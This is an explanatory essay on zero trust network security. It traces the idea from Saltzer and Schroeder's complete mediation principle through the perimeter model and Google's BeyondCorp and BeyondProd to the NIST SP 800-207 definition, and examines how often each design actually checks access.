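# Zero trust architecture and the principle of complete mediation

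## What does complete mediation ask for, and what did office networks check instead?

Zero trust architecture is an approach to computer security in which a company or government agency no longer treats a connection to its internal network as a reason to grant access. The organization decides separately about access to each file, application or service, whether the request comes from a person or a program. The usual definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that grants no trust based on location or ownership alone. In May 2021 President Biden gave the heads of US federal agencies 60 days to plan for such an architecture, according to *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023), a history of the ideas behind it.

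Complete mediation is a much older rule than zero trust. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in 1975 among eight principles for designing the parts of a computer system that guard stored information. They wrote that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were writing about single computers that many people shared, while zero trust concerns networks of thousands of machines. Still, the two sound alike, and whether zero trust applies the old rule to networks or merely renames existing practice depends a good deal on what the rule requires.

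### The rule and its wording

To authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, as a login screen does. To authorize is to grant that person or program access to something. A list of the people who may open the payroll file, for example, records authorizations. A session is a period of access that rests on one earlier authentication or authorization: an employee logs in at nine, and the system lets her work until five without checking again. Complete mediation is a rule about authorization, but it cannot work without authentication, and sessions make it harder to follow because they rely on an earlier check.

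Saltzer and Schroeder pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard. The guard compares something he knows with something the visitor holds. In their simplest worked example, a hardware register in the processor holds two numbers. The base is the lowest memory address the running program may use, and the bound is the number of locations beyond it that are also allowed. Circuitry in the path to memory compares every address the program issues with both numbers. With a base of 4,000 and a bound of 1,000, the program can read location 4,500 but not location 5,500.

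A program that could load the register with its own numbers would bypass that protection, so the hardware loads the register only when a particular bit is on. Only the supervisor program runs with that bit on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor.

Security engineers call a mechanism a reference monitor if it checks every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for someone to verify that it works. Complete mediation is only the first of these requirements, so a mechanism can meet it and still be open to tampering.

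Controlling how people share files is harder than checking memory addresses, and the rule came out of an attempt to do it. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes Multics, a time-sharing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as it ran in the summer of 1973. Every stored segment of data had an access control list of the users who could reference it and whether they could read, write or execute it. Every running process carried an identifier that it could not forge, made up of a person, a project and a compartment, such as Jones, working on Inventory, in compartment "a". When a process tried to reach a segment, the system compared the identifier with the list and denied access if nothing matched. An entry could leave parts of the identifier open, so that a single entry admitted everyone on the Inventory project.

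The Multics team worked out five design principles, though Saltzer admitted that they did so during the project and not in advance. One principle was "Check every access to every object for current authority." The word "current" matters because a system that runs continuously may store its decisions to save time, as Multics did, and authority can change after a decision is stored. CTSS, an earlier MIT system, had a version of this problem. Its users shared a file by placing a link to it in the borrower's directory, and once the link existed, nobody could withdraw access without modifying that directory.

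The 1974 rule explicitly requires a check of current authority, but the accompanying advice is mild: designers should give "careful consideration" to how changes reach the stored decisions. The 1975 version drops the word "current" from the rule but gives stricter advice. Designers should be skeptical of any proposal to gain speed by remembering the result of a check, and after a change in authority "such remembered results must be systematically updated." Saltzer and Schroeder also drew out two consequences that the 1974 principle had left unstated. The rule implies "a foolproof method of identifying the source of every request", and it applies during "initialization, recovery, shutdown, and maintenance" as well as normal operation.

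### Four tests

The 1975 passage can be turned into four tests for any system, including kinds of system that its authors never saw.

- Coverage: does a check stand in front of every access to every object, with no way around it?
- Source: can the system identify, by a method that nobody can fool, who or what sent each request?
- Freshness: if the system reuses an earlier decision, does a change in authority reach that decision?
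- Life cycle: do the checks still hold while the system starts up, recovers from a failure, shuts down or undergoes maintenance?

Whether a system checks every access to every object depends on what counts as one object. Saltzer and Schroeder treated an object as a collection of information that its creator wants protected uniformly, and compared it to the diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. If designers could define objects as broadly as they liked, almost any system would pass. The requirement of uniform protection limits how broad an object can be. If the owner wants different people to have different diamonds, one vault is the wrong design, however carefully its door is guarded.

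Applying a permission change immediately can cause problems. Suppose the owner of a file withdraws a colleague's access while the colleague has the file open. Cutting him off at once may wreck his work, but letting him finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realized that the file contains sensitive data. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized this difficulty but did not offer a general answer.

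Probably no method of authenticating the source of a request is "foolproof" over a long communication line. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the user and the line are outside the system's physical control, and that designers should be suspicious of both. The same applies to nearly everything in a network.

Failing one of these tests matters less than the wording suggests. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" states that its principles are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings." A violation is a symptom of possible trouble, and the designer should then check carefully that the trouble is accounted for or unimportant. But the paper also calls complete mediation, when systematically applied, the primary underpinning of the protection system, which it says of none of the other seven principles, so a system that departs from it needs a good justification.

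### The perimeter model

Office networks departed entirely from complete mediation, though organizations had an excuse. Spencer and Pizio report that during the 1980s organizations moved from one big shared computer to many small connected ones, and that by the end of the decade some had tens of thousands of machines running different operating systems. Organizations then connected these machines to the internet. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, slowed the whole internet and made it obvious that some of the people and programs on it were hostile.

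Office networks relied on the firewall, a device at the boundary between an organization's network and everyone else's. An administrator gives it rules about which kinds of traffic may cross and between which machines. The rules might allow email but block file transfer, for example. This approach to network security is called the perimeter model. It checks traffic at the boundary and largely trusts what is inside.

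Firewalls appealed because securing one gateway took less work than securing every machine behind it. A 1994 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, concluded that firewalls were less a solution to a security problem than a reaction to an administrative one, namely that nobody could configure so many separate machines securely. Spencer and Pizio rightly argue that the perimeter's advocates were less naive than later writers made them out to be. Bill Cheswick, who set up such a gateway at AT&T, warned in 1990 that the result was "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy centre". The 1994 workshop also warned that firewalls breed a false sense of security and lax habits behind them.

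Suppose a thief steals a sales manager's laptop that has the password for the company's virtual private network (VPN) saved on it. A VPN is an encrypted tunnel that connects a distant machine to the internal network, much as if it were plugged in at the office. When the thief connects, the VPN gateway checks the password, finds it correct and gives the laptop an internal address.

In a network that relies on its perimeter, this may be the last check he meets for some time. He reads the staff directory and the engineering wiki, which are open to any internal address. He scans for other machines and finds a test server that still has its factory password. The database beside it accepts connections from the test server, so he gets into that too. Only the payroll application has its own login, which may stop him unless the laptop has saved that password as well.

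In the morning the manager reports the theft and an administrator disables her account. The gateway will refuse the thief's next login, but the tunnel he already has may stay open until it times out or somebody thinks to cut it. Even if it closes, he already controls the test server, which never depended on her account.

The thief's move from the laptop to the test server to the database is an example of lateral movement, which is an intruder's spread from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. They trace it to the practice of giving users access to a broad collection of resources once they have authenticated and are on the internal network. They compare this to an airport, where everyone passes one checkpoint and then passengers, crew and shop staff mix in the terminal, all trusted to the level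 of that one check.

The perimeter model does badly on the four tests. It fails on coverage because a firewall can apply rules only to traffic that passes through it, and the thief's visit to the wiki never crossed the boundary. Improving the firewall would not fix this. An individual server can do its own checking, as the payroll login shows, and many perimeter networks had such servers. But the model does not require it, so what gets checked depends on how diligent each administrator is.

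To identify the source of a request, the gateway checked a password, which did not establish who was using it. The servers behind the gateway saw only an internal address, which was even weaker evidence of the source. As Kindervag (2010) pointed out in *No More Chewy Centers*, a report for the research firm Forrester, such an address is only a claim and may be forged. Anyone who looks at the traffic can learn which addresses to claim.

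Office networks also fail on freshness, because they keep using the remembered result "this machine is inside" for as long as the connection lasts, even if the authority behind it has since changed.

The evidence on life cycle is thinner, and the example here is one man's recollection of one company. Paul Simmonds, a former security chief at AstraZeneca, told Spencer and Pizio that in the 1990s the company had 137,000 active addresses inside its perimeter and about 2,500 rules in its firewall. The rules were undocumented, and he did not know what they were for. If nobody knows why a rule exists, nobody can safely remove it, so the firewall will keep admitting traffic after the reason for admitting it is gone. Saltzer and Schroeder were worried about checks weakening in this way as a system is maintained.

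A gateway at the perimeter checks every access to its object only if the whole internal network counts as one object. That holds only if the company wants the same protection for the payroll as for the lunch menu, and no company does. The more honest defense of the perimeter is the one from 1994, that checking inside was too much work and limited effort did most good at the boundary. That is a respectable reason to violate a principle originally described as a warning, but it gets weaker as the boundary leaks and as the tools for checking inside improve.

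### The turn away from the perimeter

By the early 2000s the corporate network boundary had serious gaps, and Simmonds called it a sieve that kept out the lumps. Oil companies needed data from the firms that ran their seismic surveys and maintained their rigs, and had employees working on other companies' premises. Firewalls also could not inspect the growing share of traffic that was encrypted end to end.

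Simmonds was a founder of the Jericho Forum, a group of security chiefs from large corporations, including Royal Mail, BP and Standard Chartered Bank. The group formally organized in 2003, and by Rose and colleagues' account, its work in 2004 publicized the idea of "de-perimeterization", which meant relying less on network location and on single, static defenses around large networks. The term came from a 2001 paper by Jon Measham, a researcher at Royal Mail, who drew on the example of cash machines. If a canister stains the banknotes with ink when a thief breaks in, the notes themselves are protected, so the machine around them can be lighter and stand in more places. The Forum argued that a company should likewise pull its defenses in from the edge of the network until they fit around each valuable thing. Simmonds told Spencer and Pizio that once you have shrunk the perimeter to protect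 one thing, "there is no more perimeter." The Forum thus arrived at more or less the coverage test, though Saltzer and Schroeder had started with a wall around each object rather than one around everything.

The Forum's members also told vendors that some thirty global organizations with large budgets would buy products built to their principles, which they published in 2007 as eleven "commandments". In October 2013 the Forum declared its mission accomplished. Dobson and Hietala (2013), announcing this for The Open Group, an industry standards body, argued that de-perimeterization was now an established fact, widely understood and quoted, and visible in cloud computing and in employees' use of their own devices. This is good evidence that the old boundary had dissolved, but much weaker evidence that companies had begun to check accesses behind it.

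The US Defense Department was working on a parallel idea, the "black core". Its planned Global Information Grid had to carry sensitive data over many kinds of link, some of them in hostile territory, and the department could not expect to secure them all behind a perimeter. It planned to encrypt traffic from end to end, so that it would no longer matter much who controlled the links. Rose and colleagues describe this as a move from securing a perimeter to securing individual transactions, and list it first among the forerunners of zero trust. In September 2009 the plans were still tentative, with technical and organizational problems to solve before any large deployment, according to Defense One's *Building a protective black core for the Global Information Grid* (2009). Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading a request, and with well-managed keys it helps establish who sent it, but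 somebody still has to decide whether the sender is authorized to make it.

The name "zero trust" came from John Kindervag, then an analyst at Forrester. ISC2's *15 Years of Zero Trust* (2025) traces the term to his report of September 2010, while Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates the concept to 2009. Kindervag started from the fact that almost every firewall had one port labeled "trusted" and another labeled "untrusted". Administrators plugged the internal network into the first and the internet into the second. He proposed treating both as untrusted. Three concepts followed: securing access to every resource regardless of location, giving each user the least privilege the job needs and strictly enforcing it, and inspecting and logging all traffic. He credited the Jericho Forum in a footnote. He also reused Cheswick's image of the chewy center, but presented it as a motto that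 a generation of security staff had believed in.

Only one of Kindervag's three concepts is part of complete mediation: securing every resource wherever the request comes from, which is the coverage test. Least privilege was a separate principle on the 1975 list. Inspection and logging are not part of complete mediation, and their nearest equivalent in Saltzer and Schroeder is "compromise recording", which means making sure that a break-in leaves a trace. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this applied only imperfectly to computers because a clever attacker can erase the trace. None of the three concepts is a rule about remembered decisions. Kindervag was also gloomier than Saltzer and Schroeder about identifying the source of a request, writing that identity in computer systems is "ultimately unknowable". If he is right, the foolproof method that the 1975 rule calls for does not exist, and the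 best a network can do is gather more evidence about each request.

His leading example supports this, perhaps more than he intended. In 1999 and 2000, Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software for the credit bureaus, which gave him access to clients' passwords and subscription codes. A crime ring offered him $60 for each credit report. He programmed a laptop to download the reports automatically, and it kept working for his partners until 2002, though he had left his job in 2000. They stole about 30,000 identities and caused at least $2.7 million in direct losses. The credit bureaus never noticed the theft. Ford Motor Credit, one of their customers, discovered it when it reviewed its bills and heard complaints from consumers.

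Kindervag used the case to show that automatic trust in insiders is a mistake, but the problem was mainly how the bureaus identified who was making a request, rather than network location. The laptop apparently presented valid codes belonging to client companies whose authority had never lapsed, so the bureaus' systems may well have checked every request and found it in order. The checks did not detect that the codes came from someone other than the clients, and they kept failing because the codes evidently still worked two years after a man who knew them had left. A company could move all its checks from the network boundary to individual resources and remain open to the same fraud. Much therefore depended on what the new checks would accept as evidence of who was asking. Google had to decide this when it rebuilt its internal access after the 2009 intrusion known as Operation Aurora.

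## How did Google's BeyondCorp check access to internal applications?

Operation Aurora was a sophisticated attack on Google and other companies in 2009. Google responded by rethinking how employees and their devices reached internal applications, which led to BeyondCorp, according to the web page *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google's engineers do not mention Aurora in their articles about BeyondCorp. They attribute the decline of the perimeter to mobile staff, cloud services and the growing variety of devices. The attack may well have made those familiar worries urgent.

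Most of the articles appeared between 2014 and 2018 in *;login:*, the journal of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. They describe in unusual detail how the system works. Because they are Google's account of its own system, they document the design better than the results.

The first article, Ward and Beyer's *BeyondCorp* (2014), announced that Google was removing its privileged intranet and moving its corporate applications onto the internet. Ward and Beyer argued that a company should assume its internal network is as dangerous as the public one. Access would depend on the user and the device, so the same rules would apply to an engineer in a coffee shop and one at her desk. Google still ran a network in its offices, but a laptop on it could reach only the internet, a few basic services and the systems that keep laptops configured, so an intruder on this network would not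 find a staff directory or test server there.

### The parts of the system

BeyondCorp admits only managed devices, which are machines that Google buys and maintains. A device inventory holds a record of each one. IT staff enter some of the data by hand, such as which employee has the device. Software collects the rest, including the operating system version, the installed patches and the result of the last security scan.

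Every laptop and desktop also has a certificate, a digital file that identifies it, and a matching secret key. When the computer connects, it proves cryptographically that it holds the key. According to Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016) in *BeyondCorp Part III*, nobody can clone this identity if the key is stored in a secure chip. Phones use an identifier from their operating system instead. Google uses the certificate to look up the device's record, and access depends on what that record contains, not on the certificate alone.

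A program called the Trust Inferer assigns each device to a trust tier based on its record. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, give examples of what the top tier might require: an encrypted disk, working management software, the latest security patches and consistent data from every source. Each application requires a minimum tier. Ladenheim and King explain that employees who want more control over their machines can choose a lower tier and give up access to more sensitive data.

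Google keeps a database of users and groups, which is tied to its human resources systems and changes when somebody joins, switches jobs or leaves. A single sign-on system, which is one login page for all applications, checks the employee's password and a second factor, then issues a short-lived token.

The last two parts, the access proxy and the access control engine, check requests. The proxy is a server between the internet and the applications, and web requests to the applications have to pass through it. It allows or blocks a request based on the engine's decision. NIST later named these roles the policy enforcement point and the policy decision point.

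### One request to the bug tracker

Suppose an engineer at an airport wants to add a comment to a report in Google's internal bug tracker. Ward and Beyer mention that access to the tracker could be limited to full-time engineers using engineering devices. They describe the steps for accessing a code review tool, but the steps would be the same for the tracker, which sits behind the same proxy.

1. The tracker's public internet address leads to the access proxy, so her browser connects there without a VPN. The laptop presents its certificate and proves that it has the key.
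2. The proxy has no token for her yet, so it redirects the browser to the single sign-on page.
3. She enters her password and second factor. The sign-on system validates them against the user and group databases, issues a token and sends her back to the proxy.
4. The engine checks that she is a full-time engineer, using the group database, and that her own trust level is high enough. It checks in the inventory that the laptop is an engineering device in good standing. It also compares the laptop's tier, as the Trust Inferer last set it, with the minimum for the tracker.
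5. If all the checks pass, the proxy forwards the request to the tracker. If any of them fails, the proxy refuses it.

When she adds a second comment, the proxy does not send her back to the login page, because her token is still valid. The engine still repeats step 4, as it does on every request. BeyondCorp therefore stores her identity for a while, but not her permission to use the bug tracker. If she moves to the sales department, the engine should refuse her next request once the group database reflects the move. A traditional VPN gateway would have stored both her identity and her permission until the connection closed.

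### The same request after a missed update

If the laptop misses a security update, its management software reports the old patch level to the inventory, and the change prompts the Trust Inferer to evaluate the laptop again. The Trust Inferer also re-evaluates a laptop that stops reporting, so an owner cannot keep a high tier by leaving the machine offline.

King, Janosko and colleagues (2018) say in *BeyondCorp* that users get a grace period to install a non-critical patch. After that, a laptop still missing the patch may drop to an intermediate tier with access to only some applications. A laptop missing a critical patch may be able to reach only the services that repair it.

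The engineer tries the bug tracker again. Her certificate, group membership and token are still valid, but the laptop's tier is now below the tracker's minimum, so step 4 fails. The error page has a button linking to a portal that shows why the proxy refused the request and how to fix the problem. She installs the update, the laptop reports the new patch level, and the Trust Inferer can raise the laptop's tier again.

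The Trust Inferer works out the tier in advance and the engine looks it up, so the tier is a remembered result of the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. Google does update it, as they demanded. Osborn and colleagues report that a change typically reached the gateways in less than a second. Some outside data sources could not send notice of changes, so the inventory had to poll them at intervals, which could add several minutes.

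Google could also change the rules for everyone at once. When attackers could exploit a flaw in plugins that shipped with its Chrome browser, the security team wrote a rule that sent anyone with an outdated version to update instructions. The rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes, according to Cittadini and colleagues.

This works only if the inventory reflects the real state of the device. A fully patched laptop keeps its tier if an intruder takes it over without setting off an alarm, and a stolen laptop keeps its tier until somebody reports the theft. To encourage reporting, Google doesn't give employees a replacement until they have reported the loss.

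### Coarse checks at the proxy, fine checks in the application

Google checked access at a central proxy, which let it write a policy once, change it quickly and keep one log of all requests. It could instead have required every application to consult the Trust Inferer and apply company policy itself, but Cittadini and colleagues thought this would have greatly slowed the launch of new products and changes to old ones.

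The engine works through a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. Global rules cover all applications and can, for example, bar devices in a low tier from submitting source code. Other rules apply to a single application and mostly specify who may use it, such as a certain group of vendors. The owner of an application can also set different rules for different web addresses within it, so that reading a bug report has looser requirements than editing one. The proxy ordinarily cannot distinguish between requests to the same address that differ only in their contents.

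The proxy is also poorly suited to deciding whether a particular person may change a particular record, because it would need an up-to-date copy of every application's permissions. Cittadini and colleagues recommend leaving such decisions to the application. They found little duplication between the two layers because the decisions made at each are so different.

The proxy and each application behind it authenticate each other and encrypt the traffic between them, so that the application can rely on the proxy's checks. The proxy removes the user's login credential before forwarding a request, so the application cannot reuse it. The proxy can also add information, such as the device's tier, which the application can use to determine how much detail to show.

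An application's owners decide whether it makes any finer checks. According to *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Gonçalves and O'Malley, 2019), most services that had enforced their own access control switched to relying on BeyondCorp for all authentication and authorization of users and groups. Google "encouraged" the teams behind these services to build their own finer controls.

A web application passes the coverage test as a single object because the proxy checks every request to it, but the individual records inside it may not pass. For example, the bug tracker might contain a report on an unrepaired security hole that only six people should read. The proxy admits any full-time engineer with the right laptop, so if the tracker does no checking of its own, all of those engineers can read the report, which is the 1975 problem of the shared vault. The articles do not give the number of applications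 that did their own checking, so nobody outside Google can tell how common the problem was.

Unlike the perimeter model, BeyondCorp gives an application a reasonable minimum of protection even if its owner is careless. In 2014 the default rule admitted only full-time employees on managed devices, and by 2019 it also required the device to be in the highest tier.

### Moving the company

Google could not switch to BeyondCorp all at once without stopping work, and most of the effort went into the move. By 2016 the device inventory alone drew on more than 15 data sources and had taken in billions of changes, at about three million a day, totaling over 80 terabytes. McDonald and Harl (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, put the fleet at several hundred thousand workstations, laptops and mobile devices.

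Much of the difficulty was in matching records of the same device from different sources. One source identified a laptop by its serial number, another by its hard drive and a third by its certificate. Repair staff moved parts between machines, and people mistyped labels. Even supposedly unique serial numbers occasionally appeared twice. Google audited the whole fleet before it relied on the data. Osborn and colleagues warn that mismatched records for a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or thousands of employees out of their work.

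Google built the new, unprivileged network in its final form and gradually moved devices to it from the old one. Before moving devices, engineers had to find out what would break, so they sampled traffic from the company's network equipment and compared it with the new network's rules. They also installed a monitor on employees' machines that simulated those rules while the machines were still on the old network. In one mode the monitor only logged traffic that the new rules would block, and in the other it blocked that traffic.

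A device became a candidate to move if the new rules would have allowed more than 99.9% of its traffic over 30 days. If the share was above 99.99%, Google turned on blocking, which the user could turn off if something important failed. After 30 successful days of blocking, the device was ready to move. In the process, Google also found services that it had supposedly shut down but that were still running for no clear purpose.

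Once the web applications were behind the proxy, over half of Google's devices moved to the new network within a year, according to Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017) in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*. Google then made the new network the default for all devices, site by site, with exceptions for people whose jobs depended on software that did not yet work there. But the underlying system for authenticating devices to the network took years to deploy, and assigning networks by trust tier took several more.

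Employees noticed BeyondCorp mainly when it denied them access. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports about 12 million refusals a day for web traffic alone. That is more than a dozen for each device in the fleet, so many presumably came from software that kept retrying, or from outsiders, since anyone on the internet can reach the proxy. The browser extension that sent traffic to the proxy also interfered with hotel login pages and home printers, so employees had to turn it off temporarily. New hires kept asking for a VPN out of habit. Google began withdrawing VPN access from people who had gone 45 days without using it for anything that BeyondCorp could not provide.

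Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp at first caused 0.8% of the issues that support staff handled, and later 0.3%. These figures leave out people who found a workaround instead of asking for help, but they suggest that the move was bearable.

### Traffic that did not fit

The proxy was designed for web traffic, but much of Google's software did not use the web. Engineers got some of the other traffic through the proxy by wrapping it in web requests, including SSH, a common way to control a remote machine by typed commands. Shared network drives lacked the encryption and authentication Google wanted, so Google moved most of those files to local disks with cloud backup or to Google Drive.

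Remote desktop software, which shows the screen of a distant computer, was too sensitive to delay for all its traffic to go through the proxy. The proxy instead checked the request to start a session, and the connection then ran without it. Some third-party programs similarly used an encrypted tunnel that opened after a check by the proxy and led only to the services the program needed. BeyondCorp therefore checked this traffic once per session instead of on every request. This was still better than a traditional VPN because each session gave access to much less.

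Google checked some traffic less strictly or not at all. Peck and colleagues describe letting certain programs through the proxy without a certificate because the laptop had already presented one to join the network. For a while, Google again relied on network location instead of checking the device. It also opened direct routes from the new network to some essential services, but only if their owners had a concrete plan to comply.

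Osborn and colleagues wrote in 2016 that each exception for a service had a named owner and an expiry date enforced by software. But Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues (2023) reported in *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* that full-time employees could grant themselves an exception to stay on the old privileged network by picking from a list of incompatible tasks. The new network also had holes that let any user connect directly to printers, to other machines by SSH and to an emergency chat service. These holes lasted much longer than planned and often had no obvious owner. After the early success, management lost interest, the remaining work was underfunded, and Google shut down the analysis that had shown who depended on what. The number of people with exceptions grew. Some critical work, including financial operations and physical security, stayed on the old network.

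The COVID-19 pandemic closed Google's offices, the only places with the privileged network, so many of the remaining teams moved to the ordinary VPN during 2020 and 2021. Gonçalves and colleagues admit that this was a compromise, since a VPN still bases trust on the network. However, the move gave Google known owners and some control over the permitted traffic. Google also built a narrower VPN that connects each user only to a set list of servers, and it eventually closed the three holes.

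Google also had to plan for a failure of BeyondCorp itself, which could lock out the people needed to repair it. The proxy kept local copies of its data in case a source went down, and engineers could reach the proxy for repairs by means that did not depend on it. A very small group could restore the inventory to an earlier state. To pass the life cycle test, these routes need their own checks, and the articles contain little about those checks. Gonçalves and O'Malley expected that some privileged networks would always be necessary to maintain the network and to get in during an outage.

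### BeyondProd and the checks between services

BeyondCorp controls how employees reach an application, but the application then calls other programs. Gonçalves and O'Malley noted that traffic between servers in Google's data centers did not necessarily go through BeyondCorp. Google (2019) released a paper that December on BeyondProd, its security model for those programs.

Google divides its applications into many small services and runs them on Borg, a system that distributes them across its machines. A service may move between machines, so its network address doesn't reliably identify it. Under BeyondProd, each service has its own cryptographic identity. A machine can host services only after booting verified system software. Another check, at deployment, confirms that a second engineer has reviewed the code and that Google's trusted build system produced it. This check applies to all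 services on Borg, according to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*.

When a user of a Google product opens her stored data, the product's front end calls a central service, which authenticates her and returns a short-lived ticket containing her identity. The front end then sends its request to the storage service with the ticket attached. The storage service verifies that the front end has a valid certificate and permission to call it, that the ticket is valid, and that the user may access the data. If the request passes through other services on the way, each one checks the call it receives and passes the ticket on.

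Without the ticket, the storage service would have to rely on the front end to identify the user, and an intruder who controlled the front end could request anyone's data. Requiring a ticket presumably still lets the intruder misuse the tickets of connected users, but he cannot forge one for anyone else. The check also happens where the data is stored and covers the particular data requested, which is closer to the 1975 rule than a check on access to a whole application.

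BeyondProd also covers the life cycle better, because it includes startup and code changes. It is less clear how widely Google applies it, since Google cautions in a description last updated in May 2024 that not every part of its infrastructure uses all of these technologies. Google also kept a perimeter, mainly to absorb floods of hostile traffic from the internet.

### What Google has published since

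The 2023 article appears to be the last detailed account of BeyondCorp's internal design. Some specialized work still depended on the VPN then, and Gonçalves and colleagues hoped to replace some of Google's internal tools with BeyondCorp Enterprise, the version Google sold to other companies. The 2024 text on BeyondProd states that Google now grants its employees access through a commercial product, Chrome Enterprise Premium. It lists mostly familiar evidence, namely the identity of the user and the device, the health of the device, and access control lists. It adds signals such as the user's behavior, but does not explain how heavily these signals count or how much of the older system is still in use beneath the product.

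## What does the NIST definition of zero trust require to be checked, and when?

Google built BeyondCorp for one company, whereas NIST wrote *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) to describe zero trust for any enterprise and any vendor's products. In it, Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of concepts for minimizing "uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network the enterprise views as compromised. A zero trust architecture is the enterprise's plan for applying those concepts.

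The phrase "per-request" closely resembles the 1975 rule that every access be checked. The definition's aim of minimizing uncertainty is more modest than Saltzer and Schroeder's demand for a foolproof way to identify the source of a request. Rose and colleagues write that an enterprise can reduce uncertainty but not eliminate it, which is closer to Kindervag's view of identity.

### The seven tenets

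Seven tenets spell out the definition:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. An enterprise may also count employees' own devices if they can reach its resources.
2. The enterprise secures all communication. A request from inside the office network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The enterprise grants access to each resource per session, with only the privileges that the task needs. Access to one resource does not bring access to another.
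4. Access depends on a policy that responds to circumstances, including who is asking, with what software and on what device. It may also consider the time, the place and the requester's past behavior.
5. The enterprise monitors the condition of all its devices and trusts none of them by default.
6. The enterprise authenticates and authorizes before it allows access, and keeps re-evaluating its trust afterward.
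7. The enterprise collects as much information as possible about its devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve its security.

Tenet 3 departs most clearly from the perimeter model. The thief with the sales manager's laptop reached the wiki and the test server because one check at the VPN gateway had opened the network to him. Under tenet 3, he would face a new check at each of them, even if passing it gave him access for the whole day. Much of the protection against lateral movement therefore comes from checking access at every resource, regardless of how often each check is repeated.

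Tenet 1 lets the enterprise decide how large a resource is. A personnel database is a data source, so a single check in front of it satisfies the tenet, even if the people who pass it should not all see the same records. Rose and colleagues want access rules to be "as granular as possible", but they set no minimum. So the 1975 problem of the shared vault can arise in a network that follows all seven tenets.

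### Per request or per session?

The definition calls for a decision on each request, but tenet 3 calls for access to be granted "on a per-session basis". Its explanation adds that the enterprise may have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently" rather than directly before the session or transaction. Tenet 6 provides for "possible reauthentication and reauthorization" during a session, depending on the enterprise's own policy. That policy should seek "a balance of security, availability, usability, and cost-efficiency", so an enterprise could follow the tenet and still check infrequently because frequent checks cost too much or annoy its staff.

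Suppose a human resources clerk opens a session with the personnel database at nine and closes it at five. She works on 25 records and sends eight requests about each, 200 in all, at a steady 25 an hour. Every tenth request changes a record, and the rest only read. Just after her 60th request, her manager transfers her to another department, and she loses her authority to use the database. The table shows how many of her later requests would succeed under four policies, assuming only a failed check can end the session early.

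| When the system checks her authority | Checks on an ordinary day | Requests allowed after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Before every request | 200 | 0 |
| When the session opens and before every change | 21 | 9 |
| When the session opens and every two hours after that | 4 | 40 |
| Only when the session opens | 1 | 140 |

Read literally, the definition permits only the first policy. Tenet 3 permits all four, and would even let the system open the session based on a check made an hour earlier. The second and third policies are ways of applying tenet 6. Rose and colleagues list events that could prompt a new check, including the passage of time, the modification of a resource, a request for a new resource, and unusual behavior.

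Their list does not include a change in the user's authority, although Saltzer and Schroeder said that remembered results must be updated after such a change. The omission may not mean much, since the list only gives examples and the architecture has a component that can close a session early. But the tenets do not explicitly require an enterprise to close the clerk's session when her manager transfers her.

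Rose (2022), in *Planning for a Zero Trust Architecture*, conceded that the word "session" can be "nebulous" and gave it a narrow and a broad meaning. Rose wrote for administrators at the US federal agencies that President Biden had told in 2021 to plan for zero trust.

In the narrow sense, a session is one identity's connection to one resource with one privilege, such as reading, or even a single operation. In the broad sense, it is a connection with set privileges for a period of time, and the system checks again if the user needs more privileges, the time runs out or it detects an operational change. The clerk's day could be one session in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, it could be two sessions, one for reading records and one for changing them, or 200 if each operation is a session.

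Rose treats the narrow sense as the ideal. A request to delete something from a database should trigger a new check even if it comes right after a request to read. Where an enterprise's tools cannot do this, Rose suggests logging and backups, which help detect and repair unauthorized changes but do not prevent them.

Checking every request would not guarantee that the evidence is current, either. Rose allows some checks to run on their own schedule, such as a daily check of software versions. If the software on the clerk's laptop became out of date an hour after that check, the system could consult its records before each of her remaining requests that day and still find nothing wrong.

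### From the request to the resource

The architecture's design helps explain why NIST refers so often to sessions. Rose and colleagues split the policy decision point into two pieces of software, a policy engine that decides whether to allow access and a policy administrator that carries out the decision. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource. The requester can be a person or a program, though Rose and colleagues leave open how automated agents that help run the system should authenticate themselves.

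In one version of the design, the clerk's laptop runs a software agent that handles her connections, and a gateway stands in front of the personnel database. Together they form the enforcement point. When she opens the database, the following happens:

1. The agent on her laptop takes the request and forwards it to the policy administrator.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine.
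3. The engine considers her account and privileges, the condition of her laptop, the database's minimum requirements and any current reports of attacks. It approves or denies the request and logs the decision.
4. If the engine approves, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the agent and the gateway. It may send them a network address and a session key, for example.
5. The agent and the gateway connect, and encrypted traffic begins to flow.
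6. The connection ends when she finishes her work, or earlier if the policy administrator closes it, for instance after a time-out or a failure to reauthenticate.

The messages that set up the connection travel on the control plane, which is separate from the data plane that carries the work itself. The clerk's 200 requests travel on the data plane, and nothing in these steps sends each one to the engine. Rose and colleagues describe the enforcement point's job as enabling, monitoring and eventually terminating connections. Google's engine, by contrast, evaluated every web request. An enterprise could make its gateway refer every request to the engine, but the architecture does not require this.

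NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), a draft of a later practical guide, describes a similar sequence. The system evaluates each access request, creates a secure session if the request meets the policy, and then continuously assesses the risk to maintain that access. "Request" here seems to mean a request to open a session. If the 2020 definition uses the word in the same way, it largely agrees with tenet 3 but requires much less than the 1975 rule.

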